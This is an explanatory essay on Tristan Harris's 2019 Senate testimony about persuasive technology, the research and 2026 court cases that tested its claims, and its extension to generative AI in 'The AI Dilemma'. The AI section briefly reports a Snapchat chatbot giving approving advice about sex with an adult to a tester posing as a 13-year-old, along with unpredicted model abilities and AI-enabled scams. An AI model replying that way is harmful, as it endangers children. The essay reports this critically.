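# Tristan Harris's 2019 Senate testimony on persuasive technology and its extension to AI

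## The 2019 hearing and Harris's account of the race for attention

Tristan Harris is an American technology critic and former Google design ethicist who co-founded the Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit that campaigns for changes in digital product design. On 25 June 2019, he testified to a US Senate subcommittee about persuasive technology, meaning products that companies design to change what people think or do. Harris argued that internet platforms compete for a limited supply of attention, and that this competition forces them to use increasingly aggressive techniques that exploit human weaknesses. He called this process the race for attention. In March 2023, he and Aza Raskin applied the same reasoning to generative AI in a talk called "The AI Dilemma".

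Harris told the senators that he first learned about persuasion as a child magician. When a magician says "pick any card", the volunteer feels free to choose, but the magician has already steered the choice. At Stanford University he studied in the Persuasive Technology Lab, where the subjects included habit formation, social influence and clicker training for dogs. The techniques were not inherently sinister. He and a future founder of Instagram built a prototype there called Send the Sunshine, an app meant to relieve depression. Google bought Harris's company in 2011. He tried to change Google's products from the inside but, by his own account, failed because the company had no incentive to change. He said he was addressing Congress because only outside pressure had worked.

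Senator John Thune, a South Dakota Republican, chaired the hearing. He said he had called it partly to inform a bill he was drafting, which would let people use a platform without algorithms shaping what they saw based on their personal data. *Optimizing for Engagement* (2024), the Senate Commerce Committee's published record, lists three witnesses besides Harris: Maggie Stanphill, who ran Google's Digital Wellbeing programme; Stephen Wolfram, physicist and founder of the software company Wolfram Research; and Rashida Richardson, director of policy research at the AI Now Institute at New York University.

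Much of the discussion concerned recommender systems, the software that predicts which item a user will respond to and chooses what to show next. Wolfram explained that the software reduces each video to a long list of numerical features and does the same for each person, so that similar videos lie close together and so do similar people. Another program learns from examples which videos to rank highest for which people. The method itself does not define the best video for a person. In practice, Wolfram wrote, it is usually whichever one maximises clicks or the revenue from them. The industry's broader term for what such systems optimise is engagement, meaning measured use of a product, such as watch time, clicks, shares and return visits.

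### How the race proceeds

Harris began by explaining that advertising ties a platform's profit to the attention it captures. Because people have only so much attention to give, a company that wants more of it has to become more aggressive, and so do its rivals. Harris called this a "race to the bottom of the brain stem" and described it as a sequence in which each technique stops capturing enough attention.

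The early techniques were small pieces of interface design. Pull-to-refresh makes a user drag the screen down to see whether anything new has arrived. Because there is only sometimes something new, Harris compared the gesture to pulling the lever of a slot machine. Infinite scroll removes the bottom of the page. Harris asked the senators to imagine a glass that someone keeps refilling from below, so the drinker never reaches the point where they would normally decide to stop.

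Likes and follower counts came next. They made users seek attention from one another, which Harris said was cheaper for the company than winning their attention directly. He told Senator Deb Fischer that Instagram's follow button looks harmless but gives people a number that may have risen since yesterday, and so a reason to come back today and to produce material for free. Harris blamed this stage for a rise in depressive symptoms among teenage girls, one of several causal claims he made that later research has tested.

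Harris said the competition then moved to prediction. When someone presses play on YouTube, he said, Google's servers wake up a "voodoo doll" of that person, built from past clicks, likes and views, which he compared to hair and nail clippings. The system tests one video after another on the doll to find the one that will keep the person watching longest. This is the recommender system that Wolfram described, with the "best" video defined as the one that produces the most watch time.

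Harris also concluded from this that a system that maximises watch time will always push people along a spectrum from calm, factual videos towards what he called "crazytown". That does not follow from the mechanism alone, because such a system recommends whatever holds people's attention, and whether extreme material does that best has to be measured.

Deepfakes, synthetic recordings realistic enough to pass for genuine ones, came last in the sequence. Harris told Thune that software could already infer a person's traits and could start to generate a face or message to fit them. In his prepared statement, posted by the Senate Commerce Committee, he called deepfakes "checkmate on the limits of the human mind". This step was the least developed in 2019, and he offered no example of a platform using deepfakes to hold attention.

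The sequence rests on a claim about timing. Harris said people had been watching for the moment when machines would overtake human strengths and take human jobs, and had missed an earlier moment when technology became able to exploit human weaknesses. A magician can fool an astrophysicist without knowing any astrophysics. Likewise, a system can steer a user who is far more capable in almost every respect, provided it finds the right weakness. The argument is good up to a point, since slot machines exploit human weaknesses with no intelligence at all. But Harris stretched it in his written statement, which moves from a person who loses two hours to YouTube to the assertion that algorithms "have already taken control of two billion people's thoughts". Holding someone's attention for an evening is different from controlling what that person believes, and the mechanism he described explains the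 first much better than the second.

Harris called the resulting relationship an asymmetry of power, because the platform can predict and influence users who can neither see what it is doing nor match it. His best illustration was Facebook's screen for people who try to delete their accounts, which showed the faces of friends who would supposedly miss them. Harris said Facebook had calculated which faces were most likely to make the person stay, without asking those friends. He added that a company wanting consent to collect data could wait to ask until the user was in a hurry for an address.

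He also doubted that privacy rules would remove the asymmetry, because software can infer a great deal from very little data. He cited a paper in which mouse movements and click patterns alone predicted personality traits with 80 percent accuracy. Wolfram, who disagreed with him on much else, likewise argued more generally that a system with enough related data can almost always deduce a missing fact about someone, so blocking particular items does little good.

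### A worked example

Harris described the race in metaphors and did not formalize its logic. The numbers below are illustrative and not his. Suppose a person spends 60 minutes a day on each of two apps, A and B. Either company can add autoplay, which starts the next video without waiting for a click. If only one does, it takes 30 minutes from the other.

| Minutes for A / minutes for B | B has no autoplay | B adds autoplay |
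|---|---|---|
| **A has no autoplay** | 60 / 60 | 30 / 90 |
| **A adds autoplay** | 90 / 30 | 60 / 60 |

If B has no autoplay, A can raise its share from 60 minutes to 90 by adding it. If B already has autoplay, A can raise its share from 30 minutes to 60 by adding it too. A gains either way, and B faces the same choice, so both add autoplay and end up with 60 minutes each, as they had before. Any harm, such as lost sleep or an evening the person regrets, falls on the user and is not counted in the table. The two companies therefore have little joint reason to stop, and either one would lose 30 minutes by stopping alone.

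The result depends mainly on the example's assumption that total viewing is fixed at 120 minutes. If autoplay instead lengthened the day's viewing so that each app ended with 75 minutes, both companies would have a reason to keep it, and the user would be even worse off. Harris wrote that companies "frack" attention by getting people to follow several streams at once, which enlarges the market, so he did not treat the total as strictly fixed.

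The example also assumes that revenue rises with minutes of use, that autoplay costs nothing to build, that it works equally well for both apps, and that annoyed users do not leave. Google disputed the last assumption, telling Thune in its written answers that users who lost trust in its products would go elsewhere. The risk of losing users does put pressure on a company when people notice the harm and can easily switch, but Harris would reply that they mostly do not notice it.

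### What Harris asked Congress to do

Harris's two main proposals both concerned how platforms earn money. One was to hold them to a fiduciary duty, the kind of legal duty a lawyer has to act in a client's interest. He argued that platforms present their dealings with users as a contract between equals, yet hold more compromising information about them than any therapist, lawyer or priest. He asked the senators to picture a priest whose only income came from selling access to the confession booth.

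In a written answer to Thune, Harris said that fiduciary law would make the platforms' "advertising and behavior modification business model illegal". This is a much larger demand than the comparison with doctors and lawyers suggests, and platforms could not meet it by adding a settings page. When Fischer asked what government should do, Harris pointed to subscriptions. He guessed that Netflix had far fewer dark patterns (designs that steer people into choices they did not intend) because its users pay for it. Subscription revenue depends less directly on viewing time, but it still depends on it to some extent because people tend to cancel what they do not watch.

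The fiduciary proposal doesn't address many of the harms on Harris's list, because a fiduciary, such as a lawyer, owes loyalty to a client, and those harms fall on other people. For example, he told the committee that families who avoid social media still send their children to school alongside families whom YouTube or Facebook has persuaded against vaccines.

Harris made the other proposal in his written answers to Senator Richard Blumenthal, and it fits the race for attention more closely. Energy utilities once earned more whenever customers used more. Regulators then separated profit from energy sold beyond a certain point. As Harris described it, heavy users pay a higher rate, and the extra money goes to renewable energy instead of the utility's profits. Under similar rules, a platform could profit from basic use up to a low threshold, and money from use beyond that would support a wider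 range of media and research into better technology. He also suggested that companies stop tying staff bonuses to time on site and daily users.

In the two-app example, a threshold of 60 minutes would make A's extra 30 minutes worthless to A. Neither company would gain by adding autoplay first, although each would still want it in case the other added it. The harder problem is practical, because a utility meters use and bills its customers, while people pay nothing to use an app funded by advertising. A regulator would have to measure time and claim part of the advertising revenue. Harris raised the idea in two "what if" questions and named no threshold.

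### What the other witnesses said

Thune asked Stanphill whether Google used persuasive technology, which he defined as technology designed to change people's attitudes and behaviours. "No, we do not use persuasive technology at Google," she answered. Senator Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, asked whether her answer covered YouTube. She said it did, and that Google built its products around privacy, security and control for users. Schatz replied that he did not know what any of that meant. Blumenthal found the denial hard to believe, since keeping eyes on the screen was part of the business.

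Richardson suggested that the dispute was about the definition, and that companies had a business incentive to keep it narrow. Stanphill had mentioned dark patterns alongside persuasive technology, as though the term meant trickery. On Thune's wording, though, her denial is hard to reconcile with her own evidence. Stanphill (2019), in *Testimony of Maggie Stanphill*, described Wind Down, an Android feature that turns the screen grey at bedtime to remove the temptation to scroll, and reported a 27 percent drop in nightly use among people who used it. Wind Down is designed to change behaviour, and apparently it does. The real disagreement is over whose goals a design serves and whether prolonging use counts as persuasion.

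Google did not resolve that disagreement in its later written answers. It said it optimised for "user experience rather than user engagement" and rejected Harris's image of a supercomputer pointed at each user's brain. Asked directly whether there was an asymmetry of power, it replied that users had transparency, choice and control. It did confirm that most YouTube views came from recommendations, which it defined to include the home feed and search results.

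Wolfram thought Congress would gain little by requiring companies to explain their algorithms. He said that programs that learn from examples can rarely be explained in a way a person could follow, and that a system simple enough to explain would lose much of its power. He proposed instead that platforms continue to store content, extract features and sell advertisements, while users choose an outside company to do the final ranking, much as readers choose a newspaper. Alternatively, outside companies would set constraints, such as an even balance of left-leaning and right-leaning items, and the platform would train its system to meet them.

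Google answered that people could already choose among search engines, news sites and aggregators. This doesn't address Wolfram's point about network effects, that someone whose friends are all on Facebook cannot get the same service elsewhere. Harris's account suggests a different weakness in Wolfram's proposal. Wolfram expected the platform to keep selling advertisements alongside whatever the outside company ranked, and to pay that company a commission. If the commission depended on how long users spent on the platform, the ranking companies would have the same incentive that Harris blamed for the race.

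Richardson treated transparency as an interim step towards liability. She told Schatz that responsibility should fall on the people who set a system's goals and approve its use, not on a junior employee who had no say in the design. She also wanted companies to publish an assessment of a product's likely effects before releasing it, modelled on environmental impact assessments. Her example was Waze, Google's navigation app, which helped drivers but harmed residents by sending motorway traffic down their streets. Her approach therefore covers people who don't use a platform, unlike a fiduciary duty to users. In his written answers, Harris supported the published assessments, along with her proposals on truth in advertising, protecting whistleblowers and reviving Congress's Office of Technology Assessment.

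### The off switch and Thune's bill

Near the end, Thune asked the witnesses about the idea behind his bill, a switch that would let users compare the filtered feed with an unfiltered one. None of them was enthusiastic. Wolfram expected companies to let the unfiltered version be bad. Richardson said people would need to understand what they were giving up. Harris thought most users would stay with the ranked feed because it saves them time, and he said Twitter's chief executive, Jack Dorsey, had said much the same. He had already told Senator Jon Tester that companies tend to offer an opt-out but leave the feature on by default. Thune later asked Google what share of YouTube users had turned autoplay off, but Google did not give a figure in its reply.

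Thune introduced the Filter Bubble Transparency Act about four months after the hearing, according to Sen. John Thune's office (2019). It would require large platforms to tell users when an algorithm selects content using their data, and to offer a version without that selection. The Library of Congress summary that ProPublica reproduced limits these requirements to algorithms that use data the user has not expressly provided. Thune reintroduced the bill in June 2021 with sponsors including Schatz and Blumenthal, according to *Thune, Colleagues Reintroduce Bipartisan Bill to Increase Internet Platform Transparency* (Sen. John Thune's office, 2021). That version covered platforms that collect data from more than a million users and gross more than $50 million a year.

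The Senate passed the bill in July 2024 as part of a package on children's safety and privacy (Sen. John Thune's office, 2024). The vote was 91 to 3, according to EDUCAUSE's *Senate Reintroduces Kids Online Safety Act*, but the package did not become law. On 5 August 2026, the Senate Commerce Committee unanimously approved the bill again as part of the Kids Online Safety Act, according to *Thune's Big Tech Algorithm Transparency Bill Unanimously Approved by Committee* (Sen. John Thune's office, 2026).

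Hagen (2026) reported in *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act* that the vote sent the legislation to the Senate floor, with differences from a House bill still to settle. The main dispute is over a different part of the package, the Senate's requirement that companies take reasonable care to prevent harm to minors. The House passed its version in June without that requirement, according to Birnbaum (2026), in *Meta, Google Online Child Safety Rules Advance in US Senate*. Thune's own provision is still close to the switch he described in 2019, and it would not change the link between advertising revenue and time spent.

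## How the 2019 claims have held up in research and in court

Researchers have since tested three causal claims from Harris's testimony: that YouTube pushes viewers towards extreme videos, that ranking posts by engagement rewards outrage and divides people, and that social media caused a rise in distress among teenage girls. The first claim has the weakest support, at least for YouTube as it has worked since 2019. Part of the second has good support, and researchers still disagree about the third.

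### YouTube and extreme videos

Harris told the senators that recommendations drove 70 percent of YouTube's traffic. The figure came from Neal Mohan, then YouTube's chief product officer. *Auditing the Impact of Cross-Site Web Tracking on YouTube* (2026) cites a January 2018 CNET report, which gave the figure as a share of watch time. It includes all videos people reached through a recommendation, even those they would have found anyway. *Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data* (2015) gives the example of a shopper who visits Amazon for winter gloves and clicks on a recommended hat. The shopper might well have searched for a hat next, but a count of clicks attributes the hat page visit to the recommender. The 70 percent figure therefore probably overstates how much viewing the recommender causes, and it doesn't show whether any of that viewing was extreme.

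Stanphill told Senator Tom Udall that Harris's information was "not accurate", because it reflected neither YouTube's current policies nor its current algorithm. Google had started recommending less borderline content, meaning videos that nearly break its rules or spread harmful misinformation. She said views of such videos from recommendations had fallen by more than 50 percent in the United States. Harris replied that YouTube fixed problems one at a time, and only after unpaid researchers had exposed them. Both could be right, because if one change halved those views, the recommender had been supplying a lot of them and Harris's examples were already becoming outdated. But Chen, Nyhan and colleagues (2023), in *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users*, noted that nobody had independently checked the company's figures against people's actual viewing.

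Harris described a study by Bellingcat, an investigative journalism group, accurately in his written statement but misstated it at the hearing. He wrote that more than half of the fascist activists in the study credited the internet with their "red-pilling", or conversion, and that YouTube was the website they discussed most. At the hearing, he said that 50 percent of white nationalists in the study had named YouTube as what converted them. Bellingcat had counted 39 of 75 activists who credited the internet as a whole. The study can't show how often YouTube converts people, because it included only people who had already become activists.

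The broader idea that YouTube recommended increasingly extreme videos to keep people watching predates the hearing. *Examining the Role of YouTube Production and Consumption Dynamics* (2026) lists the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci, writing in 2018, among the first to argue it. Ribeiro and colleagues produced the best-known early evidence in 2020, using more than 330,000 videos and the comments on them. They found that people who commented on milder "alt-lite" channels were more likely to comment later on alt-right ones. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* that this method cannot separate the recommender's influence from the commenters' own tastes.

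*Systematic review*, a 2022 survey of the literature, found that six of seven studies implicated the recommender in pathways to extremist content. But a pathway can exist even if few viewers follow it. One of the six studies showed that a viewer could get from an anti-extremist video to an extremist one in two clicks, which doesn't establish how many viewers do.

Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues later measured what happens when a viewer simply follows YouTube's recommendations. For *Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations* (2023), they built 100,000 sock puppets, automated accounts that imitate viewers. Each watched 100 videos of one political leaning and then followed a trail of up to 20 recommendations. The researchers scored videos from −1 (very left) to +1 (very right). Along the trail, the average score of like-minded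 videos moved from 0.77 to 0.79 for the most right-wing accounts and from −0.75 to −0.79 for the most left-wing.

That drift is very small compared with the steady tilt Harris described. The audit also partly supports him, because the share of recommendations from conspiratorial, extremist or otherwise problematic channels grew along the trail, especially for right-wing accounts. The share never passed 2.5 percent, but more than 32 percent of the accounts encountered at least one such recommendation.

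A sock puppet has no tastes, so it cannot show what a person would have watched without the recommender. *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2023) addressed this by giving four bots the first 60 videos from a real person's viewing history. One bot then watched the person's next 60 videos, while the other three followed recommendations by fixed rules, such as always taking the top suggestion. The team ran this for 125 people, 93 of whom mostly watched far-right news.

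On average, the bots that followed recommendations saw videos that were less partisan than those the person had watched, and the gap was widest for the heaviest viewers of far-right material. In a second experiment, bots switched from far-right to moderate videos. Far-right suggestions nearly disappeared from the sidebar within about 30 videos, but the homepage took longer to change.

This is the best evidence against Harris's claim to the committee that YouTube would never send people towards the calm end of the spectrum. Its weakness is that the histories date from 2021 and 2022, and these people had been seeing YouTube's recommendations all along. Some of what the method counts as their own preference may be a taste that earlier recommendations helped to form.

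Chen and colleagues studied people instead of bots, recording what YouTube recommended to 1,181 Americans in the second half of 2020 and what they watched. Only 6.1 percent watched any video from an extremist channel, and 0.6 percent of participants accounted for 80 percent of the time spent on such videos. Most views came from people who already subscribed to at least one extremist channel. Among people who subscribed to no extremist or "alternative" channel, 3 percent watched a video from one after YouTube recommended it.

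That is a small share of people, but Hosseinmardi and colleagues put YouTube's active US audience at over 250 million, so a similar rate would mean millions of viewers. Brendan Nyhan, one of the researchers, said in Dartmouth's account of the study that YouTube was still hosting these channels for free and "funneling" their videos to subscribers. The team also said the people most open to such material may already have found it before 2019.

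Liu and colleagues tested whether watching slanted videos changes people's attitudes in four experiments with 8,883 people on a site built to resemble YouTube. In three of them, participants chose up to five videos about gun control or the minimum wage. After each video, some saw balanced suggestions, and others saw three that matched the slant of that video and one that opposed it. The fourth experiment assigned people to sequences of videos that either kept the same slant or grew more extreme. The slanted suggestions changed what people watched and for how long, but had no detectable polarising effect on attitudes. Each session lasted 15 to 30 minutes, and the researchers did not rule out effects from years of viewing or on a small number of susceptible people.

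A newer French audit, *From institutional journalism to political extremes* (Figeac, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2026), is less favourable to YouTube. It ran more than 12,000 automated sessions in YouTube's French news section during the 2022 presidential campaign. The accounts had no viewing history, so the results reflect YouTube's default recommendations rather than any user's taste. Far-left and far-right politicians were disproportionately visible from the first step, and later recommendations maintained that pattern. But Marine Le Pen, Jean-Luc Mélenchon and Éric Zemmour together took about half of the first-round vote that year, so some of the prominence may reflect public interest in them. The audit also found a constant imbalance, which is different from a progressive pull towards extremes.

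Nearly all the good data dates from after YouTube's 2019 changes, so Harris may have been right about the YouTube of 2018. His explanation has held up less well than his examples, because YouTube reduced the tilt towards "crazytown" while keeping its advertising business. This reduction fits his other claim, that companies change under outside pressure.

### Outrage and division

Harris told Senator Gary Peters that every word of moral outrage added to a tweet raises its retweet rate by 17 percent. A summary attached to his written statement attributes the effect to each "moral-emotional word", which is closer to the source, Brady and colleagues (2017). They analysed more than 560,000 tweets about gun control, same-sex marriage and climate change, and their main estimate was an increase of about 20 percent per word. Their word list included approving words as well as angry ones.

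Burton and colleagues challenged the result in 2021. They found that it did not hold consistently in other sets of tweets, and that a similar model could make it look as if the number of Xs, Ys and Zs in a tweet affected how often people retweeted it. Even if the original estimate is right, it describes what people choose to retweet. Harris used it as evidence about what Twitter's ranking does, which would have to be tested separately.

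Milli and colleagues (2025) compared the tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking chose for each user with the ones the same user would have seen in chronological order. Among political tweets, 62 percent of those in the ranked feed expressed anger, against 52 percent in the chronological one. Hostility towards the other political side appeared in 46 percent of the ranked political tweets and 38 percent of the chronological ones. Users also said they did not prefer the political tweets that the ranking had picked. This supports Harris well, because the ranking showed people more anger than they would choose on reflection, though much of the anger was there without it.

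It is harder to establish whether such a feed changes people's politics. For three months around the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta gave thousands of consenting Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed. Those users spent much less time on the apps, as Harris's account of the race for attention would predict, but their political attitudes and their hostility to the other party did not measurably change. A companion experiment on Facebook cut posts from like-minded sources by about a third and also found no effect on polarisation. Bagchi and colleagues later pointed out that Meta had made emergency changes to its ranking during the study period to limit misinformation, so the feed used for comparison differed somewhat from the usual one.

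Two experiments on X, formerly Twitter, did find effects. Piccardi and colleagues (2025) used a browser extension to move hostile partisan and antidemocratic posts up or down in the feeds of 1,256 users for ten days during the 2024 campaign. People who saw fewer of these posts felt about two points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale, and people who saw more felt about two points colder.

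In a study published in *Nature* in 2026, Gauthier and colleagues assigned nearly 5,000 American users to X's ranked feed or its chronological one for seven weeks in 2023. Switching to the ranked feed made people's views on several issues more conservative but did not increase hostility between the parties. Switching away from it did not reverse the shift. The researchers say this is because the ranked feed had led people to follow conservative activists, whose posts they still saw after the ranking stopped.

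That result helps show why a few weeks with a different feed cannot settle Harris's claim, which is about whole societies over many years. Suppose ranked feeds had made an entire country ten points more hostile over a decade. Everyone in an experiment would start ten points higher, including the group that then lost the ranked feed. For the next six weeks, that group would still have the same friends, read the same journalists and hear the same politicians, all shaped by ranked feeds. The experiment might find no difference between the groups even though ranked feeds had made both more hostile.

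The same caution applies to positive results. A two-point effect over ten days may level off or fade, so it does not imply a 70-point effect over a year.

### Teenage girls

In his written statement, Harris said that "high depressive symptoms" among girls aged 13 to 18 rose 170 percent between 2010 and 2017. At the hearing, he said that the "mental health" of girls aged 10 to 14 had "shot up 170 percent" in eight years and that social media was the cause. The spoken version changes the age group and replaces a specific measure with one that has no clear meaning.

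Other measures also show a serious rise, though a smaller one. In surveys by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the share of high-school girls who reported persistent sadness or hopelessness rose from 36 percent in 2011 to 57 percent in 2021, an increase of a little under 60 percent. The size of a percentage rise depends heavily on the cutoff researchers choose for "high" symptoms, because a given increase is a larger percentage when fewer girls meet the cutoff at the start.

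The best evidence that social media harmed mental health comes from natural and deliberate experiments. Facebook opened to American colleges in stages from 2004, and Braghieri and colleagues (2022) compared students who had it with students who did not yet. Its arrival worsened an index of mental health by 0.085 standard deviations, a small but clear effect. Facebook had no like button or ranked feed at the time, so the later steps in the race for attention that Harris described cannot explain the result. The researchers pointed to students comparing themselves with one another, which Harris also blamed. Allcott and colleagues paid people to deactivate Facebook or Instagram for six weeks before the 2020 election. Emotional wellbeing improved by about 0.06 standard deviations for Facebook users and 0.04 for Instagram users.

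Neither study looked at girls in their early teens. Sceptics also have substantial evidence. Orben and Przybylski (2019) found that digital technology use accounted for at most 0.4 percent of the variation in adolescents' wellbeing across three large surveys. Ferguson (2024) pooled 27 experiments and found an average effect indistinguishable from zero. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt and his colleague Zach Rausch objected that the average had been pulled down by experiments with very short breaks from social media, which may mostly measure withdrawal. The US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine reviewed the research in 2023 and concluded that it did not support the claim that social media changes adolescent health across the whole population, but accepted that social media could harm some young people.

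Part of the difficulty is that "social media use" covers very different experiences. In *'Lately, my algorithm is trash'* (Mineo, 2026), Emily Weinstein, who studies teenagers and technology at Harvard, describes a 16-year-old whose feed was full of posts urging early marriage and children, while other teenagers' feeds looked nothing like it. A survey that records only hours of use would not capture these differences.

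Haidt also argues that the damage is collective. A girl who quits Instagram alone still lives among friends who organise their social lives on it, so an experiment on individuals would miss the benefit of everyone quitting together. This is reasonable, but it makes his theory harder to test. On current evidence, social media probably does some harm to some girls, but nobody has shown that it explains most of the rise.

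### The 2026 trials

Courts have had to decide cases while that dispute continues. New Mexico sued Meta in 2023, alleging that the company misled the public about the safety of its apps and exposed children to sexual exploitation. Harris's collaborator Aza Raskin, who invented infinite scroll, testified in the case. The show notes for *Can We Still Make Humane Technology?*, an episode of Utopias with Dr. Ramesh Srinivasan, describe Meta as accused of knowingly using addictive technologies to steer children towards harmful content. On 24 March 2026, a jury in Santa Fe found that Meta had violated the state's consumer protection law and set penalties of $375 million. A judge was to decide a separate claim that Meta had created a public nuisance.

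A day later, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in the case of a 20-year-old woman, known in court as K.G.M., who had started using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine. It awarded her about $6 million, most of it from Meta. TikTok and Snap had settled with her before the trial. Meta said it would appeal both verdicts, and Google said it would appeal the one against YouTube.

These juries answered narrower questions than the one researchers are arguing about. The Los Angeles jury had to decide whether the companies' negligence was, more likely than not, a substantial factor in harming one person. That can be true even if the average effect on teenagers is close to zero. The New Mexico jury judged Meta's conduct and public statements, and it could find a violation without deciding what caused the national rise in depression. Jurors also saw internal company documents, which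 are good evidence of what executives knew but much weaker evidence of how many children the products harmed.

The appeals could depend even less on the science. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects platforms from most liability for what their users post, and the plaintiffs in Los Angeles focused their case on design features partly to avoid it. If an appeal court rules that Section 230 covers those features too, Meta and YouTube could win without anyone showing that the features are safe.

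## How "The AI Dilemma" carried the argument to generative AI

Harris had turned to generative AI three years before those verdicts. His account of the race for attention had already reached a mass audience through *The Social Dilemma*, a 2020 Netflix documentary in which he was the central figure, and he had testified to the Senate again in 2021. In January 2023, people inside AI laboratories contacted him because they thought their employers were releasing new systems recklessly. In an interview transcribed by The Singju Post, he later said that he and Raskin interviewed "the top 100 people in AI" that month and turned what they heard into a presentation.

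Harris and Raskin gave the best-known version of "The AI Dilemma" in San Francisco on 9 March 2023, five days before OpenAI released its GPT-4 model. The talk was about generative AI, which produces text, images, sound or code. Harris said he felt as if it were 1944 and Robert Oppenheimer had called from inside the Manhattan Project to ask for outside help.

### First and second contact

Raskin set out the argument as three rules. The first is that inventing a technology uncovers a new class of responsibilities. For example, he said that nobody needed a legal right to privacy until mass-produced cameras arrived, and that the lawyer Louis Brandeis then had to invent one almost from scratch. The second rule is that if the technology confers power, it starts a race. The third is that if the racers do not coordinate, the race ends in tragedy, and no single racer can prevent that.

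"The AI Dilemma" presented social media as a race that had already ended badly. It called society's encounter with recommender systems "first contact" with AI. Harris said this fairly simple software had been enough to cause addiction, polarisation, fake news and the "breakdown of democracy", and that humanity had lost. Research supports only parts of that list, so the talk's premise was weaker than he made it sound. Generative AI was "second contact", and he expected it to do more damage because it was more capable.

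Raskin traced the new capabilities to the transformer, a design for AI models that researchers introduced in 2017. Image recognition, speech and text had been separate fields, but a transformer can treat all of them as sequences and learn to predict the missing or next piece, so an advance in one field quickly helps the others. He added that models gained abilities as they grew, and that nobody could predict which ones. One model trained to answer questions only in English also learned to answer them in Persian. Harris said ChatGPT had research-grade knowledge of chemistry, which Raskin said people discovered only after its release.

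This unpredictability mattered because companies were releasing the technology so quickly. Harris said Facebook took four and a half years to reach 100 million users and ChatGPT took two months. Snapchat had just put a version of ChatGPT at the top of its users' chat lists because, by his account, it feared losing to companies that would do the same. Raskin tested it by posing as a 13-year-old whose new boyfriend, 18 years older, was taking her out of state. Its replies were approving and suggested candles or music for the first time they had sex. This was a single conversation that Raskin designed to go wrong, but Snapchat should have caught such an obvious failure before offering the product to children.

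Harris wanted action early because of what he and Raskin called entanglement, the point where society depends so much on a technology that regulating it becomes very hard. He said social media had passed that point. A teenager without an account is left out, journalists need Twitter to promote their work, election campaigns run through the platforms, and removing one of the companies would hurt the whole economy. The British scholar David Collingridge described the underlying difficulty in 1980: a new technology is easy to change, but nobody yet knows what harm it will do, and by the time they know, changing it is expensive. By calling for early action, Harris and Raskin were asking people to act on forecasts.

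### What they wanted done

According to Harris, the AI safety researchers he had consulted agreed that the most useful step would be to slow the public deployment of large language models, the systems behind chatbots, while research continued. He compared this to how governments require makers of drugs and aircraft to test them before the public uses them. AI companies would have to show that a system was safe, instead of leaving citizens to prove it dangerous. Raskin also relayed proposals that companies check who they are giving a model to, as banks check their customers, and that a company whose model leaks be liable for what people do with it.

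"The AI Dilemma" did not say what would count as showing that a model was safe. This is a serious gap, because the talk also claimed that no technology existed for finding out everything a model could do. If makers had to rule out every hidden ability, they could never release anything. A workable rule would have to list particular dangers and set a test for each.

Harris thought companies could not slow down one at a time, so he called for a negotiated agreement like those on nuclear weapons. Raskin suggested that the heads of the main laboratories hold a televised discussion with safety experts and civic leaders, modeled on the panel that followed *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war. Raskin also presented the United Nations and the Bretton Woods financial system as responses to the nuclear age, but governments had agreed on both before the first atomic test in July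 1945. The test-ban treaties that Harris mentioned are a better precedent. Harris acknowledged that AI would be harder to contain than nuclear weapons because it doesn't depend on a scarce material such as uranium.

Harris expected people to object that a slowdown would hand the lead to China. He replied that the United States would lose through careless deployment, which would leave the country as incoherent as he believed social media had. He also said the Chinese government considered these models unsafe and did not release them to its own population. Raskin added that China often followed American work closely and benefited from open models. Meta had offered its new model to researchers 13 days before the talk, and someone leaked it online within days.

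The leak is a good argument for controlling who receives a model, but a weaker one for keeping chatbots off the market, since a company that sells access to a chatbot does not hand over the model. The point about Chinese caution was soon out of date, because Baidu opened its Ernie chatbot to the Chinese public in August 2023.

### How far the comparison with social media holds

In 2019, Harris attributed the harm to what the software was built to maximise, so his main remedies concerned revenue. In 2023 he said the new systems were "not even optimizing for anything particularly". That is not quite right, because developers train language models to predict text and then to give answers that people rate highly. But neither goal explains the dangers he listed, such as automated hacking, blackmail and scams. Those arise because companies release capabilities before anyone has worked out how to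 prevent their misuse.

Changing how companies earn money would do little about such dangers. Harris had recommended subscriptions in 2019, and OpenAI was already selling them for ChatGPT by the time of the talk. A scammer can do as much damage with a paid subscription as with a service funded by advertising. The victims may also be people who don't use the product. Raskin described a caller who records a few seconds of a child's voice, clones it and phones the parents to ask for a social security number. A duty of loyalty to users would not protect those parents. The 2019 diagnosis applies best to chatbots that companies design to keep people attached, which Harris and Raskin discussed when they predicted a race to intimacy.

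The companies' incentives also differ. In the two-app example, any harm from autoplay fell on the user, but an AI catastrophe would hurt the companies too. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company can take $10 billion of business from its only rival by releasing a model before testing is complete. If each early release adds one percentage point to the chance of a disaster that would cost each company $500 billion, it adds $5 billion to each company's expected losses.

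A company that releases early while its rival waits gains $10 billion and bears $5 billion of risk, for a net gain of $5 billion. If the rival has already released early, following it wins back $10 billion of business at the same $5 billion cost. Each company therefore releases early whatever the other does. When both do, the business gains cancel out, and the two releases leave each company with an expected loss of $10 billion. Both would be better off with an enforceable agreement to wait, so they have a reason to negotiate that companies in the attention race lack.

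If each early release added three percentage points to the risk, the company would lose $15 billion on average to gain $10 billion, and it would wait even without an agreement. A race is most likely when companies think the risk is small or, as is usual, count only their own losses. An agreement also requires each side to check that the other is complying. This supports Harris's focus on deployment, since outsiders can see public releases much more easily than research.

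But his remedy would do little to slow a different race, in which companies use AI to build better AI. Raskin told the audience that AI differs from nuclear weapons in this respect, because "nukes don't make stronger nukes". He later said in Masters of Scale's *The race no one can win* that whoever automates coding first could in theory gain a runaway lead, and with it the power to out-hack every enemy. A company could pursue that lead with models it never releases. Slower deployment would reduce the revenue that pays for research, but companies would still have an incentive to pursue the lead, and a company that expects to win outright has less reason to sign an agreement.

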